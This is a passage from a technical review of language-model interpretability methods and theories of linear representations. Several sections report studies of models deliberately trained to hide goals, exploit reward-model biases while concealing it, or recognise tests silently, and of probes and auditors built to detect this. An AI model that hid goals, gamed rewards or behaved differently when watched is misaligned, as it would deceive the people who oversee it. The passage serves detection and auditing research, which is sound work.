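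The 8% figure is also uncertain. If the vector contained anything besides the representation of being tested, subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour. The 8% figure is more believable than 0%, but it isn't a direct measurement of what the model would do with real users.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

Nanda still rates sparse autoencoders highly for generating hypotheses. His main example is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had teams of researchers compete to find it. Most teams succeeded, and one with access to a sparse autoencoder won easily. In another study, autoencoders beat established methods at suggesting why people click on some headlines more than others. Researchers could not have trained a probe in either case, because they did not yet know which property mattered.

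The evidence from the auditing game is weaker than it first appears. In later tests, automated auditors succeeded only when their autoencoder had been trained on the same documents as the suspect model, so the autoencoder may have worked partly as a way of searching those documents. Simpler methods can also uncover secrets. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a word without ever saying it, and both autoencoders and methods that used only the model's text could often recover the word.

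### Describing activations in words

The tool that found signs of unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 dispenses with the fixed dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of a language model. One receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and has up to about 500 tokens to describe it, and the other has to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured by

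FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The researchers first taught both copies with summaries of ordinary text, which gave a score of 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

This formula doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

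The clearest success involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, it answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Descriptions from four other conversations also named the eventual language well before the answer began. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they then found such examples in the training data.

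This is good evidence because the faulty data existed independently of the descriptions. A linear probe might have detected that the model represented the user as Russian, but nobody had a reason to train one.

The descriptions can also be used to make steering vectors. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the new lines were garbled.

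Measuring whether a model represents a situation as a test is harder, because nobody knows the right answer. The researchers took descriptions at 50 tokens in each response and checked whether any referred to a test. This flagged two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as it should. But in a blackmail test, where the method sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, it found fewer cases than simply reading the model's text did.

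The method also did well in an automated version of the auditing game, in which one Claude model audited another. The audited model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained on data that included invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which are the models that score answers during training. It then learned to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. With natural language autoencoders, the auditor could find the underlying cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. But when the auditor could search the early training data that contained the invented documents, plain text search worked well and the descriptions from natural language autoencoders added nothing.

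The copy that wrote the descriptions started out as the suspect model, so its own weights already contained information from the invented documents. Some of the answer may therefore have come from those weights rather than from the activation. An auditor who only wants a lead can mostly ignore this, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to establish what the activation contained. A linear probe is much less open to this objection because it can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers it receives.

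Natural language autoencoders also produce false claims at a substantial rate, which further training didn't reduce. For example, one description generated for a passage on Korean history included a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they then check by other means.

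Describing activations in text takes too much compute for constant monitoring. At 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens, while a probe needs one dot product per token. The study didn't compare the two on a concept known in advance, so it gives no reason to replace probes where they already work.

### The workspace lens

The Jacobian lens takes more work to build than a probe but is almost as simple to use. Each of its directions represents the model's tendency to output a particular token, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the term "J-space" for the set of points that can be made by adding up a few of these directions.

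The title of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) refers to a theory from neuroscience. The paper introduces the theory by contrasting the brain activity that adjusts a person's posture, which the person doesn't notice, with a plan about where to go shopping, which the person can describe and reason about. According to the theory, information becomes accessible in this way when it enters a shared workspace that many parts of the brain can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function in Claude, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

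They tested this by changing activations as well as reading them. They swapped an activation's values along two of the lens's directions, leaving the rest unchanged, to see whether the model would go on to reason with the substituted concept. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This suggests that the model uses the information in these directions for some tasks and not for others.

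The lens also revealed concepts that the researchers had not specified in advance. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, it showed "reward" and "bias". In one trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not.

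A training experiment also tested whether the model reasons with representations of things it might say. If it does, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change its behaviour when it isn't interrupted. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations as well, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations largely reversed the improvement.

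The lens covers only single-token concepts, although extensions can handle some phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed the work with one of its researchers and wrote a commentary on it.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. Their questions also led the researchers to extend the report while it was in progress. Their commentary is useful outside scrutiny, but it isn't an independent replication.

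### The dispute over pragmatic interpretability

Critics of the pragmatic approach doubt that better scores on chosen tasks amount to understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* says, "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." It also objects that a model that describes activations in words can invent the thoughts someone wants to monitor. The false claims that natural language autoencoders make support this objection.

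*Balancing Rigor and Utility* is more sympathetic. It broadly agrees with the change of direction but objects that the team gives researchers no way to notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking the problem it stands for. Deception probes show the danger, since those that succeeded in their developers' own tests often failed on other kinds of lie.

Other researchers defend the ambitious programme itself. In the interview, Nanda lists the arguments he hears most often:

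- Researchers may eventually understand so much of a model that the remainder hardly matters.
- Aiming for complete understanding produces useful tools along the way, and sparse autoencoders are an example.
- A method that loses to probes today might overtake them in a year or two.
- Nobody may know in advance what deception looks like inside a model, in which case methods that need no labels are the ones that matter most.

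He finds the second argument reasonable but doesn't agree with it. He replies to the third that a method likely to be useful in two years should probably be doing something useful now, and that losing to simple baselines is a bad sign, though he concedes that the prediction can't be disproved in advance. On the fourth, he agrees that the field needs good methods of discovery but thinks it put too much of its effort into one of them.

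Nanda also argues that proxy tasks leave room for curiosity. His team lets researchers explore freely for a limited time, usually about two weeks, and then asks them to show that their findings help with an objective task. One such task is finding a model's hidden goal. This tests understanding directly, so the criticism that the approach only improves a metric doesn't apply to tasks of this kind. The complaint that proxies can stop working still applies, because a team could find every goal its colleagues planted and miss one that arose on its own.

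Researchers are still developing the elaborate methods. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes early experiments with sparse autoencoders that average over a whole conversation turn instead of reading one token at a time.

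## Why would language models store concepts as directions?

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If true, it would explain much of the success of probes and steering vectors, but not why a network with many non-linear steps would represent concepts this way. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the output layer, the training process, the training data and the way layers exchange information.

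Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all the concepts they use as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some of them this way. One counterexample refutes the strong form, and researchers have found several, such as circular representations of the days of the week. The weak form is very hard to refute, because even if one concept has no direction, others still might, and new models keep appearing. A good explanation should therefore predict which concepts will have directions, and in which layers.

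### Three versions of the hypothesis

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that researchers use "linear representation" to mean at least three things. The paper defines a concept as anything that can change while the rest of the meaning stays the same, such as whether a word is English or French, or whether it refers to a man or a woman.

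- **Subspace.** Pairs of words that differ only in the concept have vectors that differ in the same direction. The step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read the concept from an activation. More exactly, the log-odds of one value against the other are a weighted sum of the activation's numbers.
- **Intervention.** Adding a fixed vector to an activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

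It isn't obvious that any of these implies the others. At the last layer, though, we can work out how they are related.

### The log-odds of two words

A model scores each possible next token t by the dot product of its final activation h with the token's output vector u_t, which is its row of the matrix W_U. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(u_t·h) / Σ_s exp(u_s·h)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so it is the same for every token and cancels when we divide one probability by another:

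p(queen) / p(king) = exp(u_queen·h) / exp(u_king·h)

Taking logarithms gives

log [p(queen) / p(king)] = (u_queen − u_king)·h

The log-odds between two possible next tokens therefore equal the dot product of the final activation with the difference between their output vectors. If that difference is "queen" minus "king", a dot product of 0 means the two words are equally likely, and a dot product of 2 means "queen" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "king". The difference vector is a linear probe for this choice that needs no training.

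This equation holds for every pair of tokens, even in a model with random weights, so it can't show that the model has a general direction for gender. That also requires the subspace version, in which the differences for "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman" and all similar pairs are positive multiples of one vector g. Then g·h measures gender for all of them, which is how Park and colleagues derive the measurement version from the subspace version. Directions like g can also be cleaner than trained probes. If the French texts in a probe's training data are mostly about men, the probe may use signs of gender to detect French, but a direction computed from matched word pairs avoids this.

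Steering needs a different vector from the one that measures a concept, because adding that one can also change other concepts. Suppose the step from "king" to "queen" in the output vectors, which measures gender, is (1, 0), and the step from "king" to its French translation "roi" is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of both "queen" and "roi" against "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" unchanged, because 1 − 1 = 0.

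*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object. Suppose we double the first number in every activation and adjust the rest of the model so that its behaviour stays the same. The steering vector (1, 1) must become (2, 1) to have the same effect, while the probe (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. Whether a probe and a steering vector have the same numbers therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

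Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one need not support another. Their example is a study of refusal in which Arditi and colleagues added a vector at its full length to make models refuse, but used only its orientation when they erased it. Both interventions worked, but they support different claims about what the "single direction" is.

### Testing the formal versions

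Angles between vectors raise a similar problem, because a model's predictions don't determine them. The predictions depend only on dot products between activations and output vectors. Stretching all the output vectors along some axis and shrinking the activations along the same axis to compensate would change the angles between output vectors but leave the predictions the same. Park and colleagues therefore define a new measure of angle, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. With this measure, each concept's probe and steering vector point the same way. In the model's ordinary coordinates, the steering vector is C⁻¹g, where g is the probe vector and C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors.

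They tested these ideas on Llama-2-7B with word pairs for 27 concepts. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. The direction from French to Spanish, computed only from word pairs, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction did not. After "Long live the", the model's top prediction was "king". Adding enough of the male-to-female steering vector made "queen" the top prediction and pushed "king" out of the top five.

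Most pairs of unrelated concepts were also nearly perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence. The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Lee and colleagues add that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Random vectors would not make word pairs line up or turn "king" into "queen", so those results are more convincing.

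The definition by word pairs also leaves out concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the formal hypothesis to such concepts.

### Why would different word pairs share a direction?

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers two reasons why training would give all male–female pairs the same direction. The paper uses a simplified model of language in which a set of yes-or-no concepts determines each token. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the next word refers to royalty but not whether it is "king" or "queen". The language model learns a vector for each context and one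 for each token, and their dot products determine the probabilities of the next token.

One reason applies to contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the odds of female against male are the same in all these contexts, whatever the other concepts are. A well-trained model must then satisfy

(u_queen − u_king)·h = (u_woman − u_man)·h

for the activation h of every such context. The two differences must therefore be the same, except in dimensions that none of these activations use. The condition holds if all the concepts are statistically independent, but real text rarely meets it. The odds that a person is female are different in a passage about medieval kings and in one about nurses.

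The other reason applies to contexts that make the gender clear. After "She ruled the country as its", the word "king" should have almost no probability, so the log-odds of "queen" should keep growing during training. Many vectors could produce this growth. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. In problems of this kind, these steps gradually turn the weights towards the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Every male–female pair has to separate the same two classes of context, so all the differences turn towards the same direction.

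Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified problem with one concept and fixed context vectors. As training continues, the cosine similarity between the differences approaches 1. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If training also changes the context vectors, the difference between female and male contexts turns towards the same direction, provided all the vectors start out perpendicular to each other and equally long.

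They also simulated training with three to seven concepts whose relationships and odds they chose at random, so the equal-odds condition generally failed. The average cosine similarities were still at least 0.97. Similarities were much lower in Llama-2-7B, although the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned more closely with French–Spanish word pairs than with pairs for unrelated concepts.

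*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives some support to the assumption that training finds the right odds. If the context vectors are fixed, gradient descent produces output weights that match the true log-odds of the tokens that can follow each context.

All these proofs assume that the activation goes straight into the output layer. As Lee and colleagues stress, this means the results of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the last layer. The proofs can't explain many of the most useful results, which come from middle layers. Studies of sentiment and toxic language found that probes and steering worked best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. The sleeper-agent probe and Google's probes for Gemini also read middle layers.

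### Concepts that are common and useful

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (ICML 2026) addresses why linear probes can read some concepts easily and others hardly at all. Language models learn by reducing cross-entropy, an error measure equal to the average of −log(probability of the actual next token). The paper assumes a fixed list of interactions (combinations of input features) and a layer with too few dimensions to keep them all. Under these assumptions, reducing cross-entropy leads the model to keep the interactions that are both common in the data and useful for predicting the next token, and to store them in a form that a linear probe can read.

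In the simplest case, where the interactions don't overlap, each one's priority depends on its commonness multiplied by its usefulness. Suppose one interaction has a commonness of 0.2 and a usefulness of 1, and another has a commonness of 0.01 and a usefulness of 10. The products are 0.2 and 0.1. A model with room for only one would keep the common interaction, even though the rare one helps ten times as much when it occurs.

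In general, interactions do overlap, and the theory then predicts only which subspace the model preserves, not how that subspace divides into separate, named concepts. A probe can find a direction for politeness there even if politeness isn't one of the units in which the model organises its information.

The theory's predicted directions became the easiest to read linearly in synthetic data, in transformers trained for the purpose and in existing language models. They were also the best directions for steering in the controlled settings.

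If the rule also holds for the models behind chatbots, a concept that matters to people can still be hard to read because it rarely helps predict the next token. This could make rare kinds of deception harder to detect, although chatbots also go through later training with other objectives. The theory also takes the list of interactions as given, so it doesn't explain how a model comes to compute them.

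### How directions form during training

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) calculate how directions develop during training, including in layers before the last. Their basic example has two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). For each colour, they subtract the average activation for circles from the average activation for squares. The cosine similarity between the two differences, α, measures how similarly the network represents shape for the two colours.

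This number also predicts how well a probe trained only on red shapes will work on blue ones. Under mild assumptions, the share of errors is about

Φ(−sα)

where s measures how far apart the blue squares and circles are relative to their scatter, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. If s is 2, the probe makes about 2% errors when α is 1, 16% when α is 0.5, and 50% when α is 0. A concept can therefore be easy to read in each of two settings even though a probe trained in one of them fails in the other, as many deception probes do.

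The two differences diverge when the activations also depend on the combination of shape and colour. This combination sets red squares and blue circles apart from red circles and blue squares. If ν is the strength of the combination divided by the strength of shape alone, then

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

To find what training does to ν, Yang and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer and no non-linear steps. They proved that at the end of training

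ν_final = √(ν_input × ν_target)

where ν_input describes the raw inputs and ν_target the outputs that the network has to learn. For example, if ν_input is 0.5 and ν_target is 0.08, then ν_final is 0.2. The values of α are 0.33 for the inputs, 0.85 for the targets and 0.67 for the trained network. With three hidden layers instead of one, the last hidden layer would reach 0.78. Extra layers bring α closer to its value for the targets, so depth makes directions more consistent when the targets are more consistent than the inputs.

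During training, each distinction grows at a rate that depends on the product of its strength in the inputs and its strength in the targets. This resembles the rule about commonness and usefulness, but the two theories define these quantities differently.

If the starting weights are small, α can rise close to 1 and stay there for a long time before it falls to its final value. Researchers who examine a model partway through training might therefore find cleaner directions than they would after more training.

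Non-linear steps make directions less consistent. For two common types, Yang and colleagues prove that the step never moves α further from 0. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google language model, by removing the non-linear function from the MLP just before the activations they read. This increased α for all 18 language pairs they tried. Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of them, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

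The exact formulas depend on the strong assumptions that the network has only two concepts to learn, its output weights are always the best possible, and it reduces squared error instead of cross-entropy. Small image networks that broke several of these assumptions still responded as predicted to changes in depth and starting weights.

### How often words appear together

The training data offers a more direct way to predict which relations will be linear. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) studied relations of the kind that Hernandez and colleagues had tested, such as the one between a country and its capital. It found a correlation of 0.82 between how well a linear function could replace the model's computation and how often the subjects and answers appeared together in the training data.

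Linear functions worked consistently once the subjects and answers of a relation had appeared together often enough. The threshold was 1,097 times for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for the smaller OLMo-1B. The researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, which are often mentioned together, but not between companies and their chief executives, which are mentioned together less often. The result for chief executives fits what Hernandez and colleagues found in GPT-J.

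The threshold has exceptions, such as the relation between stars and their constellations. The evidence is also only correlational, and capitals differ from chief executives in ways other than frequency, such as changing much less often. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers would have to train models on texts that mention the same pairs more or less often.

These results also concern a different kind of linearity. Park and colleagues ask whether one vector separates two values of a concept, while Merullo and colleagues ask whether one matrix converts many subjects into their answers. A model could have a direction for "is a company" without having a linear function from companies to chief executives.

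### How layers read and write

A transformer's structure gives its middle layers a reason to use directions as well. Leaving aside the rescaling steps, each neuron in an MLP adds the following vector to the residual stream:

σ(w·h) v

Here w is the neuron's input weight vector, v is its output vector and σ is a non-linear function. The neuron computes its result non-linearly but stores it as a distance along the fixed direction v. A neuron in a later layer can read that result in one step if its own input weights point along v.

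*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses this argument to explain why linear representations are the natural format for neural networks. It accepts that a network could store information in other ways and recover it over several layers, but suggests that this would usually be inefficient. The argument therefore doesn't prove that models must use directions.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, try to turn the argument into a theorem. Suppose a later part of the model reads a concept from an activation h through a dot product w·h, and the result is the same whenever the concept has the same value. Then two activations with the same concept value can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so everything that part of the model uses lies along w. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that something in the model reads the concept linearly, which is most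 of what we wanted to explain.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around to 0 at 97, using a small neural network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the activations feeding into that network was right only about 20% of the time. From some random starting points, the model instead learned to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs.

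Representations can therefore be linear when the computation that uses them is non-linear, but they don't have to be. This weakens the theorem as an explanation for middle layers, because most of the computation that uses their representations is non-linear. The next layer starts with dot products, but many non-linear steps follow before the model produces an output.

Saurez and colleagues also checked whether a word and a description of the same thing share a direction. They used the activation for "France" as a probe for phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Without any training, this method picked the right country out of five 83% of the time in Llama-3-8B, and the right kind of animal out of six 84% of the time. It picked the right emotion out of six only 52% of the time. These figures come from the best of the model's many attention heads, so a head chosen in advance would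 probably do worse.

John Hewitt, who helped develop the probes for sentence structure, warns against inferring too much from the architecture. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, he accepts that each activation is a sum of what earlier layers added. But if we add a vector at layer 10, later layers receive a different input and compute different outputs, so the final activation doesn't simply change by that vector. The architecture guarantees a predictable change only at the last layer, where the log-odds are a linear function of the activation.

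Hewitt acknowledges that residual connections may make it easier for training to find solutions in which added vectors remain useful in later layers. He thinks steering and the logit lens should be judged by how well they work, because the architecture can't justify them in advance.

### How many concepts fit in one vector?

An activation with 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and language models probably need many more concepts than that. Superposition gets around this limit by using nearly perpendicular directions, but this causes interference, which means a probe for one concept also responds slightly to others.

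Suppose an activation is a sum of concept directions a_j, each multiplied by that concept's strength z_j. A probe b_i for concept i then gives

b_i·h = z_i (b_i·a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (b_i·a_j)

The sum over the other concepts is the interference. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 averages 0 and is typically about 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or 0.016. If 20 other concepts are active with a strength of 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical interference is

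√20 / 64 ≈ 0.07

A concept with a strength of 1 will therefore read as about 1 ± 0.07, and an absent one as about 0 ± 0.07. A threshold of 0.5 separates them easily. As more concepts become active at once, the readings get worse:

| Other active concepts | Typical interference |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 |

Interference between concepts depends on how many are active at once, not how many the model could represent. A passage about French cooking doesn't activate the concepts for chess openings or tax law, so these can share the space with little interference.

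Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, calculate how many dimensions a model needs if every reading must be accurate for every possible combination of active concepts. They separate two claims that others often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of directions. Linear accessibility means that a dot product can recover each weight. For m concepts, of which at most k are active at once, the number of dimensions that suffices grows in proportion to

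- k log(m/k) if the method for reading the concepts can be non-linear;
- k² log m if it must be linear.

A linear method provably can't do much better, since it needs at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. Letting a probe add a constant and apply a non-linear function at the end doesn't help much.

For a million concepts with 20 active, the expressions in the list come to about 216 for non-linear reading and 5,500 for linear reading. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these values show how the requirements differ but are not actual dimension counts. Doubling the number of active concepts roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for non-linear reading and quadruples it for linear reading.

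The k² comes from the worst case, where the interference from all k concepts has the same sign and adds up, so each contribution must be k times smaller than the permitted error. Random contributions mostly cancel, so the example with 20 active concepts works with fewer dimensions than the worst case would require. In both cases, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as few concepts are active at once.

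Garg and colleagues also show that the directions of different concepts need not be nearly perpendicular. Each concept's probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' directions, as the probe for "cat" is to the direction for "happy". This is also why the vector for steering differed from the one for measuring in the example with "queen" and "roi". So a small angle between two concepts' directions doesn't show that the model confuses them.

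Non-linear readouts need fewer dimensions than linear ones, so capacity alone can't explain why models would use linear readouts. With a linear readout, though, a later layer can use the information immediately. A model may therefore do best to store the information it often needs in linear form and other information more compactly, but none of these studies measured that trade-off in a language model.

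### Which explanations fit together?

Most of these explanations answer different questions and can be combined. The output layer requires the final choice between words to be linear. Gradient descent gives similar word pairs a common direction. How common and useful information is helps determine whether it survives in a limited space, and the co-occurrence thresholds roughly fit this. Directions are easy to read, which helps explain why earlier layers use them, and superposition allows enough of them to fit.

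Researchers disagree about what causes linear structure. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a by-product of learning probabilities, regardless of architecture, while Saurez and colleagues attribute it to linear connections within the architecture. The modular-division experiment supports the architectural explanation, because linear structure stopped being reliable when the output layer became non-linear. However, the proofs by Jiang and colleagues assume a linear output layer, so the experiment doesn't contradict them and is only evidence against extending their conclusion to networks without one.

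We may not need these theories to explain some of the success of probes, since even a wide random network can make smooth properties of its input linearly readable. The theories are more relevant where probes work clearly better on a trained model than on an untrained one, or where steering along a direction has the predicted effect.

No theory explains why probes and steering often work best in the middle layers. In the linear networks that Yang and colleagues solved, the consistency of directions either rises or falls steadily from the first layer to the last, so it can't peak in the middle. The last layers of a language model may replace general information about the text with details about the next word, but nobody has derived this from the way models learn.

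It is also unclear when a concept will have one direction and when it will need several, a question Saurez and colleagues leave open. Their theorem needs only one dimension for a yes-or-no concept, yet researchers have found families of directions that control refusal. The theories work best for choices between specific words, such as "king" and "queen". A refusal can begin with many different words, and a deceptive answer may contain the same words as an honest mistake, so an explanation based on word pairs doesn't easily extend to refusal or deception.

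## Which representations are not simple directions?

Some concepts are not represented by a single direction. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral, and some small recurrent networks distinguish positions in a sequence by the size of a vector instead of its direction. Linear probes can still read the circles and spirals, so these shapes are weaker evidence against linear representation than they seem. Steering vectors rely on stronger assumptions than probes do, and those assumptions fail more easily.

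### What would refute the hypothesis?

The distinction between the strong and weak forms of the linear representation hypothesis comes from *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024). The weak form covers "some or many" of the features a network uses, and the strong form covers "all (or the vast majority of)" them.

A single counterexample refutes only the claim that all features have directions. Refuting the claim about the vast majority would require showing that exceptions are common, but there is no agreed way to count features. For example, Smith asks whether "dog" is one concept or a combination of all the breeds. Refuting the weak form would require showing that hardly any features have directions, and Smith thinks there is strong evidence against that. But a long list of concepts with directions doesn't establish the strong form, because researchers may have found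 only the cases that suit their methods.

One commenter on the essay reported that many concepts had not steered well in a large test, and took this as weak evidence against the strong hypothesis. It is weak because the test could have missed a direction that exists. Smith would consider it stronger evidence to find a structure, such as a circle, that clearly does something in the model but can't be described in terms of single directions. In a later review on the essay's LessWrong page, Smith wrote that the title should have said the strong hypothesis "is wrong".

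### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to search for features that span more than one dimension. A sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction, so it tends to cover a circle with many similar directions. The researchers grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. They found circles for the days of the week and the months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

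Two separate one-dimensional features can together form a two-dimensional pattern. Latitude and longitude, for example, fill a plane but could be separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or into parts that are never active together. Dog breeds might split in the second way, if each breed has its own direction and a text activates only one.

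A circle splits in neither way. If the days lie at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, their coordinates are the cosine and sine of their angles:

| Day | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
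| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The coordinates aren't independent, because a first coordinate of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the second. A separate linear probe can read each coordinate. The first probe alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, but the two together identify every day. A single linear probe can also detect one particular day. For example, the score 0.62 × first + 0.78 × second is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday.

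The circle is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every concept has one direction, but it is consistent with the looser claim that every concept occupies a small flat subspace, here a plane. Engels and colleagues say their circles are linear in this looser sense.

The difference matters more for steering, because no fixed vector moves every day forward by one. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). Moving forward a day requires a rotation. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems about days and months, such as which day comes two days after Monday. Intervening on the circles supported the view that the models use them for this arithmetic.

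### A ring or seven points?

If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, the positions between them may also have meaning, perhaps Monday night or uncertainty between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this. Mentioning an early hour moved the activation for a day towards the previous day, and mentioning a late hour moved it towards the next.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea in more detail, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days, then moved the layer 2 activation along it in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Small changes to the activation also had the least effect around the seven days, and these stable regions extended inwards and outwards from the curve like spokes. Earlier research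 had found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie in stable regions, so this suggests that the model doesn't normally use the stretches of the curve between days.

They also looked for texts that would fill the gaps:

- **Time of day.** In sentences such as "It was 9 am on Monday", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. The hour moved a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" moved it about as far.
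- **Uncertainty.** Sentences that left the day uncertain mainly moved activations along the spokes, not from one day towards another.
- **Ordinary text.** Activations from excerpts of web pages that ended in the name of a day formed seven clusters, with little between them.

Steering the model halfway to the next day around the circle barely changed the hour it predicted for a train. Steering by the same amount along the part of the early–late difference that lay outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day along a direction outside that plane.

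Part of the step-like pattern may come from the vocabulary, which has names for seven days and none for the points between them. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the words for days from the output, the pattern weakened but did not disappear. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, also gave a smoother change than steering at layer 2. This smoother change fits *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which reports that following the curve moves a model smoothly from one set of output probabilities to another.

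A straight line can be a poor route between two points on a circle. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday is about (0.05, 0.22), near the centre and far from every day. But if the days are seven separate states, following the circle isn't necessarily more meaningful, even where it changes the output smoothly. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, in which models arranged a cyclic concept in a circle but didn't use the circle for the calculation. The shape of a set of activations, like a probe's accuracy, can therefore suggest that a model uses a structure when it doesn't.

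### Numbers on a spiral

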